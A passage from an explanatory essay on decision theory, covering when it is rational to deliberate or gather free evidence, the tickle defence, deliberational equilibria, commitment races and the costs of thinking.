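Ye also applies the principle to a clock with four positions, where a bet on odd or even wins 40 cents if correct and loses 60 if not. After a glance, the person can't rule out the true position or its two neighbours. Suppose the position they take to be the middle of this range is the true one 80% of the time, and is otherwise one of its neighbours. If they plan to bet according to that position, they gain 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.60 = $0.20 on average. If they instead conditionalize on the three positions, they will bet the other way and lose 40 cents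 on average.

It is questionable whether anyone could follow this plan, because a glance was supposed to leave the person unable to tell which of the three positions was the middle one. Ye answers that something must guide the person's action after a glance, even if they don't know what it is, and that plans should be about that thing. The plan then works, but only because the person responds to the clock more exactly than Ahmed and Salow intended.

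Ye sets aside cases where acts are evidence about the states, so the principle doesn't cover Newcomb's problem or Finkelstein's boxes. Maher's result extends the same reasoning to these cases for a causal chooser who controls their later choices. The example of the bettor with the unwell horse shows that this reasoning doesn't extend to every evidential chooser.

### Always looking and never acting

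Skyrms warns that even if a single free look is never harmful, it doesn't follow that a person should take every free look they are offered. Suppose there is always more free information, and the person can put off the decision for any finite time. If they always accept free information, they will never act.

Suppose you will win $100 for answering a question correctly, and each free look halves your chance of being wrong. You have a 50% chance of being right without looking, 75% after one look and 87.5% after two. At every point, taking one more look and then answering is better than answering now. But if you choose to look again every time, you will never answer and will win nothing.

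Good's theorem compares choosing now with looking and then choosing, so it can't justify a rule that never reaches a choice. Skyrms says that inferring that a whole strategy is good because the theorem supports each step is a kind of fallacy of composition. He concludes that we must evaluate whole strategies of deliberation. In the example, "look ten times and then answer" is worth about $99.95, while "look whenever looking is free" is worth nothing. No strategy is best, since eleven looks would be slightly better than ten, but almost any fixed limit is much better than none.

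A similar problem can arise when thinking is the only source of information. Skyrms describes two opaque boxes, A and B, and a demon who is good at predicting which one a person will choose. She puts money in the box she predicts they won't choose, $1,000 if it is A and $1,100 if it is B. A person about to take either box will think that the money is probably in the other, so they may go back and forth forever. The demon will boil them in oil if she catches them choosing at random.

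Thinking might lead this person to make no choice at all, so it would be a mistake to describe their options as "choose now" and "think for free, then choose". If the person begins with even odds about where the money is, taking B is worth $550 to them. Thinking first is worth only $495 if it leads to a choice 90% of the time and doesn't improve that choice. Skyrms points out that CDT can recommend choosing immediately in such a case, even though each further thought would cost nothing.

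His remedy is to count the possibility of never deciding as a drawback of the whole strategy. One can avoid it by setting a time limit and a default for when the time runs out. A default that involves choosing at random would be fatal with this demon, but "take B if I am still undecided in ten minutes" would be safe.

### Plans fixed before thinking

Resolute choosers carry out plans they have made. Under updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, people should act on the plan that would have looked best from an earlier standpoint, even if they never made that plan.

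In the usual example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the expected gain from being someone who pays is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After you have seen tails, paying just loses you $100. A resolute chooser will pay if they planned to before the toss, but if they first hear about the arrangement after the coin has landed, they have no plan to keep. An updateless chooser will pay in either case, because paying is part of the plan that would have been best before the toss.

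Suppose the predictor uses a remote digit of π instead of a coin, asking for the $100 if the digit is odd and paying the $10,000 if it is even. If you think odd and even are equally likely, the plan to pay is again worth $4,950. But if you work out the digit first and find that it is odd, you will no longer see any benefit in paying. An updateless chooser could do the calculation safely, because they would act as if they hadn't done it.

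This requires a standpoint from before the calculation, and it is hard to say how early that should be. A logically omniscient person has no such standpoint, since they were never unsure about the digit. A real person can't ignore all their thinking, because they had to think to work out that the plan was worth $4,950. So the theory needs reasonable credences about mathematics, as well as a principle for deciding which calculations are part of making the plan and which are later discoveries.

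It is also unclear whether everyone has a reason to become updateless. Finnveden argues that an evidential chooser would build a successor that isn't updateless, because the successor would help people only on the basis of its builder's correlations.

Thinking first can be especially risky when the thinking is about other people's choices. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo described what he called "commitment races", in which each side wants to commit itself before it has worked out what the other will do. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, and each can demand either $7 or $3. Each gets what they demand unless the total is more than $10, in which case both get nothing. If Alice works out that Bob will demand $7, her best reply is to demand $3. But if Bob foresees that she will work this out and demand $3, he has a reason to demand $7. Alice might have done better to commit to $7 before thinking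 about what Bob would do.

EDT and CDT can disagree about whether Alice should work out Bob's demand before making her own. Suppose Bob has already made his demand, based on an almost perfect forecast of what Alice will do. He demanded $7 if he expected her to work out his choice and adapt to it, and $3 if he expected her to demand $7 without thinking about him. Under EDT, working out his choice is worth about $3 and demanding $7 straight away is worth about $7. CDT treats Bob's demand as fixed whatever Alice does. If she thinks each demand equally likely, working it out and replying is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = $5, while demanding $7 straight away is worth 0.5 × 7 = $3.50. So CDT recommends thinking and EDT recommends not thinking. They disagree in the same way about whether to look inside the opaque box when someone pays a cent for looking.

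An evidential Alice could avoid the harm by binding herself to work out Bob's choice and then demand $7 regardless, as long as Bob would foresee this too. But Bob can do the same, and if both are bound to demand $7, neither gets anything. Demanding $7 without knowing the other's demand is better than demanding $3 only if the chance that the other side will demand $3 is more than 3/7, or about 43%. Evaluating whole plans therefore moves the competition to an earlier point rather than ending it, and each side must fix its plan knowing less about the other.

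### Whether one can choose a plan that one will later reject

So far we have assumed that a person can choose to look and then take one box. A sophisticated chooser will object that this plan isn't available. Once the person has looked, they will prefer to take both boxes, whichever theory they follow. If they act on their preferences, as rational people normally do, they will not carry out the plan, so they should not count its $990,000 as something they can get by looking.

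Ahmed and Salow report a similar dispute about the Allais preferences. A bookmaker might let someone with these preferences pay $1 to choose before learning whether the lottery number is above 11. The person pays and takes the certain million. This looks wasteful, since they could have accepted the free information and taken the million anyway. Some philosophers reply that the person wasted nothing, because they would have switched to the gamble after learning that the number was 11 or lower, so keeping the million for free was never available to them.

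The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in 1990. According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), he thought that a single agent could reach a "cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". On this view, a sophisticated chooser treats their later self like an opponent whose moves they can only predict. As a result, they may pay to avoid information when another plan would have given them the same result for free. The paper also acknowledges that a fundamental problem for McClennen is whether people are psychologically capable of carrying out resolute plans.

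Others deny that a person's choices at different times must fit together in this way. Ahmed and Salow compare the person to two prisoners who each act rationally and both end up worse off. If rationality applies only to the person at each moment, every choice can be rational even though the sequence wastes money. Ye thinks the dispute may depend on what an agent is. If an agent is a series of selves with separate interests, the later self has no obvious reason to carry out the earlier self's plan. If an agent is one person extended over time, it seems inconsistent to judge that taking one box is best if the million is there, and then not take just one box when the million is there.

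We can separate two questions here. The first is whether a particular person would carry out the plan, and this is a matter of fact. Someone who gives a lawyer irrevocable instructions before looking has made the whole plan into a single present act, and the objection no longer applies. Without such a device, the person can estimate how likely they are to give in. Suppose they look with the plan of taking one box whatever they see, but have probability x of taking both, and the predictor is 99% accurate in either case. Looking is then worth:

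(1 − x) × 990,000 + x × 11,000 = 990,000 − 979,000x

Even a 1% chance of giving in makes looking worth $9,790 less than declining. With the slightly better plan, which takes both boxes only if the million is missing, looking is worth at most $10 more than declining, so the person should look only if their chance of giving in is below about 1 in 98,000. Finkelstein's boxes require much less self-control. Keeping to the plan is worth 0.2 and giving in is worth −0.5, so CDT recommends looking if the person is more than about 71% likely to keep to the plan.

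The second question is whether carrying out the plan would be rational, and we can't answer it from a record of past behaviour. It matters even to someone who cares only about predictions, because if rationality requires taking both boxes after seeing them, anyone certain of remaining rational must also be certain of breaking the plan. The answer depends on whether a good reason for adopting a plan is still a reason for carrying it out once its benefits no longer depend on what one does. Defenders of resolute choice have to explain why anyone should leave $1,000 in an open box, while the problem for defenders of sophisticated choice is why a rational evidential chooser should pay up to $979,000 to prevent themselves from making a choice they expect to be rational.

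## Whether deliberation gives evidence about the person deliberating

People who think about a choice also learn about themselves. They may notice how much they want an option, or which way they are leaning. Usually this has no bearing on which option is best. But in Newcomb's problem and similar cases, a person's wants and leanings are evidence about the state of the world, so deliberation is partly research on oneself. EDT and CDT can differ on whether this research is worth doing.

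### Noticing how much one wants to smoke

In the early 1980s, the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used this kind of evidence to defend EDT. In the standard example, a gene causes both a craving for cigarettes and a disease, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose half the population has the gene, and exactly those people will get the disease. A strong craving affects 80% of people with the gene and 20% of people without it. Whether or not they have the gene, 75% of people with a strong craving smoke, and 25% of people without one do.

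| | Smokers who have the gene | Non-smokers who have the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65% | 35% |
| People with a strong craving | 80% | 80% |
| People without a strong craving | 20% | 20% |

Let smoking be worth 1 and the disease −10. An evidential chooser who hasn't considered how much they want to smoke will use the first row. Smoking has an expected value of 1 − 6.5 = −5.5 and abstaining −3.5, so they abstain. If they notice a strong craving, they will use the second row, where smoking has an expected value of 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining −8. EDT now recommends smoking, because the craving is already evidence of the disease and smoking adds no further evidence. CDT recommends smoking in both cases.

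Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the craving is like a tickle that the person can feel. Eells argued that a rational person always has something equivalent to the tickle. According to *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023), Eells assumed that whatever causes a rational person to perform a symptomatic act does so through their beliefs and desires. If they know what they believe and desire, the act gives them no further evidence about its cause. Jeffrey made a similar argument about a person's beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential chooser with this self-knowledge would take both boxes, so the defence doesn't help people who favour EDT for recommending only one.

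### Where the defence fails

David Lewis objected that some people don't know their own minds, or act on something other than their beliefs and desires, and that decision theory should advise them too. Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since it requires people to weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. This reply is reasonable if the only problem is a lack of self-knowledge. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich further objects that someone might know their beliefs and desires without knowing how these produce a choice, and the choice could then still be evidence.

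Sometimes the correlation doesn't depend on beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) examines a rule that Jeffrey briefly favoured. The rule is to choose an act that still looks best, by evidential standards, when you suppose that you have finally decided on it. Suppose two similar prisoners must each decide whether to confess. They get four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who has decided to confess can assume that the other probably has too, so not confessing would mean ten years instead of four. The rule therefore favours confessing, as CDT does.

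Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the prisoners might also be alike in how they fail to carry out their decisions. If whatever stops one from confessing probably stops the other too, then failing to confess is a sign of a one-year sentence. By 1983 Jeffrey had given up the rule. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* notes that self-knowledge can't remove the correlation between these failures, because they don't result from the prisoners' beliefs and desires alone. Sobel thinks shared failures of this kind are possible but implausible, and prefers a different counterexample.

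His example is a person in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. They also believe that the screen flashes a subliminal message if and only if there is popcorn, and that they will almost certainly go only if the message influences them. Suppose their credence that there is popcorn is 0.05, but 0.95 given that they go, and that finding popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10 and staying about 0. Going then has a causal value of 0.5 − 9.5 = −9 and an evidential value of 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.

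Deliberation makes this worse, because as the evidential chooser becomes more confident that they will go, they also become more confident that there is popcorn. The correlation may eventually disappear, as Eells predicted, but only because they are nearly certain that there is popcorn whether or not they go. Removing the correlation is enough in Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. But going for popcorn is better if there is popcorn and worse if there isn't, so the result depends on which of these the person has come to believe.

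A defender of EDT could reply that someone who goes because of a calculation should realize that the message didn't prompt them. Sobel mentions another version that avoids this reply, in which the manager reliably predicts who will want popcorn and stocks it accordingly.

### Deliberation that stops too early

Skyrms doubted that deliberation would lead an evidential chooser to take both boxes even in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger sets out his model, which makes two assumptions. The person gradually becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently has the higher value. And the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing shrinks to zero as they become certain of either choice. The difference in value between the acts is:

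V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × gap − 1,000

An undecided person sees a large gap and leans towards one box. The gap shrinks as they become more confident of taking one box, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts are equally good. Deliberation then stops, leaving the person, in Skyrms's words, "almost sure that one box is the way to go". Only someone who starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up certain of taking them.

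Huttegger answers that a tie is no reason to stop learning about oneself. If the person keeps examining their inclinations, the gap will fall below 0.001, taking both boxes will become the better act, and they will end up certain of taking both. He accepts that this doesn't work if the predictor knows things about how the person decides that the person can't discover. He argues that such a person can't see their choice as based purely on their own reasons. But the usual form of Newcomb's problem stipulates something like this kind of predictor, since nothing the person notices while thinking is supposed to change how accurate they think the predictor is.

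### Whether this self-knowledge is worth having

Even if deliberation would remove the correlation, an evidential chooser may have no reason to deliberate. Skyrms claims that requiring them to absorb all the evidence from deliberation is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility as EDT defines it. In the smoking example, for instance, suppose the person can examine how much they want to smoke, and that choosing to do so is no evidence about the gene. They know they will then smoke, whatever they discover, so examining themselves is worth 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. Abstaining without this examination is worth −3.5, so they would give up as much as 0.5 units of utility to avoid finding out how much they want to smoke.

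So the tickle defence relies on information that EDT can recommend avoiding. This matters less when people can't avoid it. Someone who already feels a strong craving can't choose not to have noticed it, and EDT then recommends smoking. But the defence was supposed to apply to anyone who deliberates carefully, and EDT may recommend against careful deliberation.

Skyrms claims that in CDT, absorbing this evidence is "almost a consequence" of maximizing expected utility. If thinking uses no resources, Good's theorem favours taking account of whatever it reveals. A causal chooser who does this can't settle on an act that looks worse once they are about to perform it, because they will notice this as they approach the decision and reconsider. Skyrms says "almost" because thinking does use resources and may never lead to a choice. Maher's result adds another exception, for cases where the decision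 to deliberate is itself symptomatic.

### The demon and the two boxes

The demon who puts money in the box she predicts a person won't take shows how this feedback works. There is $1,000 if the money is in A and $1,100 if it is in B. Let x be the person's credence that they will take A, and suppose the demon is almost perfect. Then the money is in B with probability x and in A with probability 1 − x, so the causal values are:

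U(A) = 1,000 × (1 − x)

U(B) = 1,100 × x

| Credence in taking A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.476 | $524 | $524 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $550 |
| 1 | $0 | $1,100 |

Someone who begins with even odds will prefer B. If they become certain of taking whichever box they currently prefer, they will switch back and forth forever. To avoid this, Skyrms proposes that they change their credences less abruptly, since anyone who thinks they may change their mind isn't yet certain what they will do.

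*Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) describes one rule for doing this. The person multiplies their current credence in each act by the act's value, then divides by the credence-weighted average value of the acts. Starting from 0.5, the average is $525, and the new credence in A is 0.5 × 500 / 525 = 10/21, or about 0.476. At that credence both boxes are worth about $524, so the rule leaves it unchanged. In this example the rule reaches 10/21 in one step from any starting credence except 0 and 1.

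The $524 is a causal value, not what people tend to win. Whichever box they take, they nearly always find it empty. If the demon is 99% accurate, the evidential value of A is $10 and that of B is $11, so an evidential chooser who keeps to these figures will take B.

The change from 0.5 to 0.476 is also odd because the person could have predicted it. By condition M, someone who is certain that deliberation will bring them to 0.476 should already be at 0.476. This kind of deliberation can therefore help only people who haven't yet worked out where it leads, just as arithmetic helps only people who don't already know the answer.

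### Three shells and no decision

Skyrms's choice among three shells shows what can go wrong if the person doesn't stop deliberating. As before, shell 2 holds $10 if the predictor expected the person to choose shell 2 and $200 if he expected shell 3. Shell 3 holds $20 if he expected shell 3 and $100 if he expected shell 2. The predictor will have the person shot if they try to choose at random.

Suppose the person thinks they are very unlikely to choose shell 1 and equally likely to choose either of the others. Shell 2 is then worth about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 200 = $105, and shell 3 about 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = $60. If they deliberate, they will become more confident that they will choose shell 2, which makes it less attractive. They will settle on a credence of 2/3 in choosing shell 2 and 1/3 in choosing shell 3, where each is worth about $73.

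If they are unable to choose at that point, they get nothing. By their initial credences, choosing shell 2 immediately is worth $105 more than getting nothing, even though each step of deliberation is free. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because there may be no later choice, and Skyrms counts that risk as a cost of deliberating. Requiring a ratifiable act doesn't help, because the only one is shell 1, with its ten cents.

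### Whether one must deliberate to the end

Even if people can choose at the resting point, it is less clear whether they must reach it before choosing. Arntzenius thinks they must, and that this requirement has to be added to CDT. His example is Egan's button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is again worth 10 to a non-psychopath and −100 to a psychopath, and would make the person 90% confident that they are a psychopath. Someone who follows CDT and initially thinks they are very unlikely to be a psychopath will decide to press and then immediately regret the decision. Arntzenius holds that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee such regret.

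He proposes that a rational person's credences about their own acts must be at a resting point when deliberation ends. In this case, the resting point is a credence of about 0.10 in pressing and 0.09 in being a psychopath, at which pressing is worth 0, the same as doing nothing. (Arntzenius gives 10/110 and 9/110, but at those figures pressing is still worth 1.) He adds that an ideally rational person would be at the resting point from the start.

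On this view, decision theory evaluates credences about acts rather than the acts themselves, which Arntzenius admits is odd. A person with a credence of 0.10 in pressing still has to press or not. Schwarz says the resting point could be just a set of credences, or it could be a state of indecision that a random process then resolves. Arntzenius favours the first interpretation because people rarely have a suitable random device. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal often depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

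Joyce agrees that people should deliberate to the resting point, but thinks CDT already requires it. He compares someone who acts on their first calculation to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at one they have already been dealt. The player can work out the odds without looking, but would be foolish to act on them. Joyce argues that you should likewise act on your expected utilities only once they reflect all the free evidence about what your acts would cause, including evidence from the calculation itself.

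Joyce applies this to another of Egan's cases, in which you are deciding whether to shoot a despot. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them much more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. Shooting is worth −30 if you have the lesion and 10 if you don't, and not shooting is worth 0. At first, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But learning that shooting looks better makes you more confident that you will shoot, and therefore that you have the lesion. Your credence that you have the lesion settles at 0.25, where shooting is worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as not shooting. Joyce concludes that you may then do either.

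You will regret whichever act you choose, but Joyce, unlike Arntzenius, doesn't think that foreseeable regret rules out an act. If you shoot, you will believe that you probably have the lesion and should have refrained. But you now think there is only a 25% chance that this regret would be justified, and your expected utilities already take that into account. Joyce keeps this view even if 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1% of people without it do. Critics will find this hard to accept, since in that case nearly everyone who shoots misses. Joyce answers that nearly everyone who refrains passes up a chance to succeed.

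The comparison with blackjack is imperfect because, before looking at a card, the player expects their credences to stay the same on average. In the lesion case, deliberation moves your credence from 0.20 to 0.25, and anyone who understood the process could predict this. Shooting immediately is worth 2 by your initial credences, and deliberating before choosing either act is worth no more. So if we treat deliberation as an act and evaluate it with those credences, even a small loss of utility from deliberating makes it a mistake. Joyce can reply that a perfectly rational person who regarded themselves as free would never have had those credences. But then his requirement comes from a standard for beliefs rather than from the expected utility of deliberating.

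In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) rejects both versions of the requirement. He thinks CDT correctly evaluates acts at every moment of deliberation, using the person's credences at that moment. Its evaluations can change because the evidence changes. Someone who is interrupted, or for whom further thought isn't worthwhile, can rationally act before reaching the resting point. Armendt notes that Joyce's principle concerns free evidence and doesn't address deliberation that isn't free. He also suggests that people who recognize that deliberation will end in a tie can just pick one of the tied options without calculating the resting point. This would also help the person with the three shells, as long as the predictor doesn't count picking as choosing at random.

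### Whether one can predict one's own choice

All these accounts give the person deliberating credences about what they will do. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that people can't have such credences while they are still deciding, because "deliberation crowds out prediction". Bets illustrate the problem. Someone with a credence of 0.476 in taking box A should think 47.6 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if they take A. But if they care about the dollar, they can buy the ticket and then take A, so the price they would pay is a poor measure of their credence before the offer.

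The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a bet used to measure someone's credence about their own act to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. This doesn't show that the person has no such credence, and Joyce holds that people can legitimately have credences about their own acts while they deliberate. Someone still deciding whether to accept a job can think they will probably take it, and start looking at flats nearby. Joyce adds that people who regard themselves as free don't have to base these credences only on their past behaviour, because a decision is itself new evidence about what they will do.

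Levi's objection would damage EDT more than CDT. EDT uses the probability of a state given an act, which is normally defined by dividing by the probability of the act, while CDT can use the person's credences about the states alone. But the objection would also undermine Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce's account of how deliberation reaches a resting point, which relies on credences in acts even for someone who follows CDT. The objection doesn't apply to noticing a craving or a present inclination, because that doesn't require predicting one's choice.

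### What would settle the disagreement

Whether self-knowledge removes a particular correlation is an empirical question. For smoking, researchers could compare smokers and non-smokers who report equally strong cravings, and see whether the smokers still get the disease more often. In a case with a predictor, they could ask people to write down, just before choosing, how likely they are to take one box. If, among people who wrote 60%, the predictor had more often predicted one-boxing for those who then took one box, their choice would carry evidence about the prediction that deliberation hadn't revealed, and the tickle defence would fail for them.

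No experiment could show whether someone must take account of this evidence before acting. An evidential chooser may calculate that it is better not to know how much they want to smoke, and a causal chooser may calculate that it is better to take shell 2 immediately. Both calculations use the credences that deliberation would change. If people may use those credences to decide whether to deliberate, then deliberation is an act like any other, and it may sometimes be rational to refuse it even when it is free. If, as Joyce holds, they may not rely on those credences until they have taken account of all the free evidence, then the requirement to do so comes before any calculation of whether to inquire. Joyce needs an argument for that requirement that doesn't rely on the benefits of deliberating, because deliberating may have no expected benefit by the person's initial credences.

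## Whether the costs of thinking belong among the consequences

Joyce's requirement covers only free evidence, and thinking is rarely free, since it takes effort and delays the act. Some theorists subtract these costs from the value of the outcome, as the bettor subtracts the tipster's fee. Others treat a person's mental limits as fixed and ask what is the best anyone could do within them. Still others leave the costs out because they think decision theory is about which act is right, not how to find it.

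### Paying for each piece of evidence

In Halpern and Pass's model, agents choose programs instead of acts, and the cost of thinking is part of the outcome. One of their examples shows how this can make it rational to ignore evidence. An agent must guess a hidden digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can first read a series of signals, each of which independently matches the digit with some probability above one half. Reading each signal takes effort c, so an agent who reads m signals gets 1 − mc for a correct guess and −mc for a wrong one.

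Suppose each signal is right 80% of the time and c is 0.03. Guessing without reading anything is worth 0.5, and guessing after one signal is worth 0.8 − 0.03 = 0.77. A second signal can at most produce a tie with the first, so it is useful only as a step towards a third. A sensible policy is therefore to keep reading until one digit is ahead by a certain number of signals:

| Stop when one digit is ahead by | Chance of guessing correctly | Average number of signals read | Value |
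|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 | 0.80 |

The best policy is to stop when one digit is ahead by two. If the first two signals are both 1, the agent stops and guesses 1. If the next four signals were all 0, someone who read all six would be 94% confident of 0. The agent still made no mistake, because after two signals the expected benefit of reading on was less than the effort.

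The same policy can move two people's beliefs further apart. Suppose one person starts out undecided and the other 80% confident of 1, and the signals are 1, 0, 0, 0. The second person stops after one signal, 94% confident of 1. The first person reads all four and ends up 94% confident of 0.

The best argument for counting the costs of thinking among the consequences is that an outcome is already supposed to include everything the person cares about, so no new principle is needed. Someone who would rather win after five minutes' thought than after an hour's values the two outcomes differently, so the outcomes should have different utilities.

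But someone who can keep adding costs can make almost any habit look rational. Halpern and Pass explain why people stick with what they have by supposing that each alternative takes effort to analyse. In some cases, though, people stick with what they have even more when there are more alternatives, which a fixed cost for each alternative analysed doesn't obviously explain. So Halpern and Pass plausibly suggest an additional cost of getting started, which rises with the number of alternatives. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) accept that their framework requires only that a computer could carry out each strategy, and that any further restrictions come from particular assumptions about cost.

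Counting the cost of thinking can also change which strategies are stable. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each choose at random are in equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but making a fixed choice costs 1 and choosing at random costs 2. Whatever the other player does, some fixed choice is at least as good on average as a random one and costs less, so neither player will randomize. But if both make fixed choices, at least one of them could do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. We therefore can't find the best strategies by treating thought as free and deducting its costs afterwards.

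### Working within fixed limits

Some limits on thinking, such as a poor memory, can't be eased by accepting a smaller prize. The economist Andrea Wilson modelled this kind of limit with finite automata, which are simple machines that are always in one of a fixed number of states and move between them in response to signals. An automaton's current state is its only memory.

In Wilson's model, which Halpern and colleagues describe, the world is either good or bad and never changes. An automaton gets one signal per round, and in each round there is a small chance that it has to make its one decision. An agent with unlimited memory would count every signal, but Wilson showed that the best automaton with N states responds only to the strongest signal on each side. Its states are numbered in order from 0 to N − 1. It moves towards 0 after the strongest signal that the world is good, and away from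 0 after the strongest signal that it is bad. Once it reaches either end, it very rarely moves back.

Early evidence can therefore have a lasting effect, even though reading a signal costs nothing. Take two automata with five states each, one starting in state 1 and the other in state 2. If the early signals suggest that the world is good, they move to states 0 and 1. If the later signals suggest that it is bad, the first automaton is likely to stay in state 0 while the second moves all the way to state 4. The first then acts as if the world is good, and the second as if it is bad. (Halpern and colleagues accidentally give these two decisions the wrong way round.)

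Halpern and colleagues extend the model to a world that sometimes switches between good and bad. In each round, the automaton can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that yields 1 if the world is good and −1 if it is bad. It gets a signal about the world only when it takes the risk. Their automaton plays safe in its lowest state but occasionally leaves that state to try the risk again. In simulations where the world had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each round, an automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4 per round, compared with at most 0.5 for an agent that always knew whether the world was good or bad.

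Russell and Subramanian generalize this approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected utility of all the programs its machine can run, given the environments it may face. A chess program that examined every line of play would run out of time before it found the best move, but some program always meets the bounded-optimal standard. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them will have the best expected results under tournament conditions.

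In one example, a program can use three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is in exactly 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second procedure. But the deadline might instead be equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, as it might for a machine that has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. The 7-second procedure then has only a 30% chance of finishing, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 50% chance, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no program does better. The machine doesn't need to weigh the cost of thinking for each letter, because its designer has already done so.

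The case for this treatment is that we shouldn't hold an agent to a standard that nothing with its brain or hardware could meet. The resulting standard is good for a designer but less useful to a person facing a choice, who can't install a better program and doesn't know which program would be best. Russell and Subramanian can't identify the best chess program for their small computer either, and they construct optimal programs only for very simple machines. The treatment also has a problem like the one resolute choosers face, since the program that does best over a lifetime may do badly in the present case.

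The distinction between limiting thought and penalizing it is not sharp. Halpern and colleagues point out that a limit on the number of states can be expressed as a penalty, for example one that is zero up to N states and prohibitive beyond that. Russell and Subramanian also allow for a loss of utility from delay, but as a feature of the environment. If each second loses a fixed amount, their best program uses the procedure whose answer is worth most after subtracting the loss from the time it takes. Penalties and limits still differ when the stakes change. A larger prize can make it worth reading more signals despite the penalty, but it can't give an automaton more states than its limit allows.

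### Leaving the costs out

Schwarz observes that decision theory recommends choosing an option with the highest expected utility, which is not the same as recommending that people calculate expected utilities first. On this view, thinking takes effort, but that effort does not affect which act is right, just as the difficulty of a sum does not affect its answer.

Which act is best is a separate question from how much thinking it takes to identify that act. Suppose that, given the evidence, one of two drugs has a higher expected utility for a patient. One doctor can work this out in a minute, and another needs an hour. If the patient's condition doesn't change in that time, both doctors should give the same drug, since it would be strange for the right treatment to depend on how good the doctor is at arithmetic.

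But the doctor's options include giving a drug now and calculating first, and calculating delays treatment, as it did for the patient in intensive care. The delay is irrelevant when comparing the drugs with each other, but it matters when comparing calculating with acting now. If a theory evaluates acts by their results, there must be a reason to exempt calculating. If calculating isn't exempt and the theory still assumes an ideal reasoner, it again faces Schwarz's argument that calculating is never the best option.

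Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, makes a related objection. Being rational includes making good use of one's means, so any mental effort needed to follow a supposed rule of rationality always counts against the rule. A person could therefore be irrational for working through the rule when a quick guess would have been nearly as good, even if the rule is right about which drug is better.

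### The cost of deciding how much to think

Once we count the cost of thinking, we also have to count the cost of deciding whether to think. Reading signals until one digit is ahead by two was the best policy in the example above, but working out the table takes far more effort than reading a few signals. Halpern and Pass say that they don't count the effort of working out which program is best, and they assume that players already know this from experience or analysis. This assumption is reasonable for someone who makes the same kind of guess every day, but not for someone who will make it only once.

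Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives an example of how the problem grows. A person can take $100 for certain, or a prize worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They can also try to test the number first. But they may not know how hard that would be, or whether their calculator can do it, so they might start by buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language. They may be just as unsure whether those steps are worthwhile, and so on.

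Smith (1991) asks in *Deciding How to Decide* whether there is a regress problem. Lin points out in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that in daily life people do stop deliberating about how to decide at some level, and takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop.

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that a regress like this refuted any theory on which an intelligent act needs intelligent planning beforehand. Mongin thinks Ryle rejected these theories too quickly. He develops an argument he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988, on which a regress is harmless if the theory gives the same recommendation at every level from some level upwards. He then argues that when people try to optimize, the recommendations may never stop changing from level to level.

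Mongin's example is a firm that chooses its output according to the wage rate, and pays the same wage to the programmers who work out the best output. Suppose the best output is 10 units when wages are low and 6 when they are high. The firm's rule is "make 10 if wages are low and 6 if they are high". Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to use if it prescribes more outputs. So when wages are low, the firm would do better to use the cheaper rule "always make 10", and when they are high, "always make 6". At the next level, the firm therefore adopts the rule "use 'always make 10' if wages are low and 'always make 6' if they are high". But this rule also prescribes two different things, so its cost gives the firm a reason to replace it too, and the same happens at every later level.

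The example is weaker than it first seems. If "always make 10" and "always make 6" cost the same to use, the firm makes the same output at every level, and only its way of arriving at that output changes. "Always make 10" is also a low-cost way to find the best output only for a firm that already knows the best output is 10, like the program that outputs "prime" without testing the number. Mongin himself says he has an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and that the conclusion depends on the assumptions about costs.

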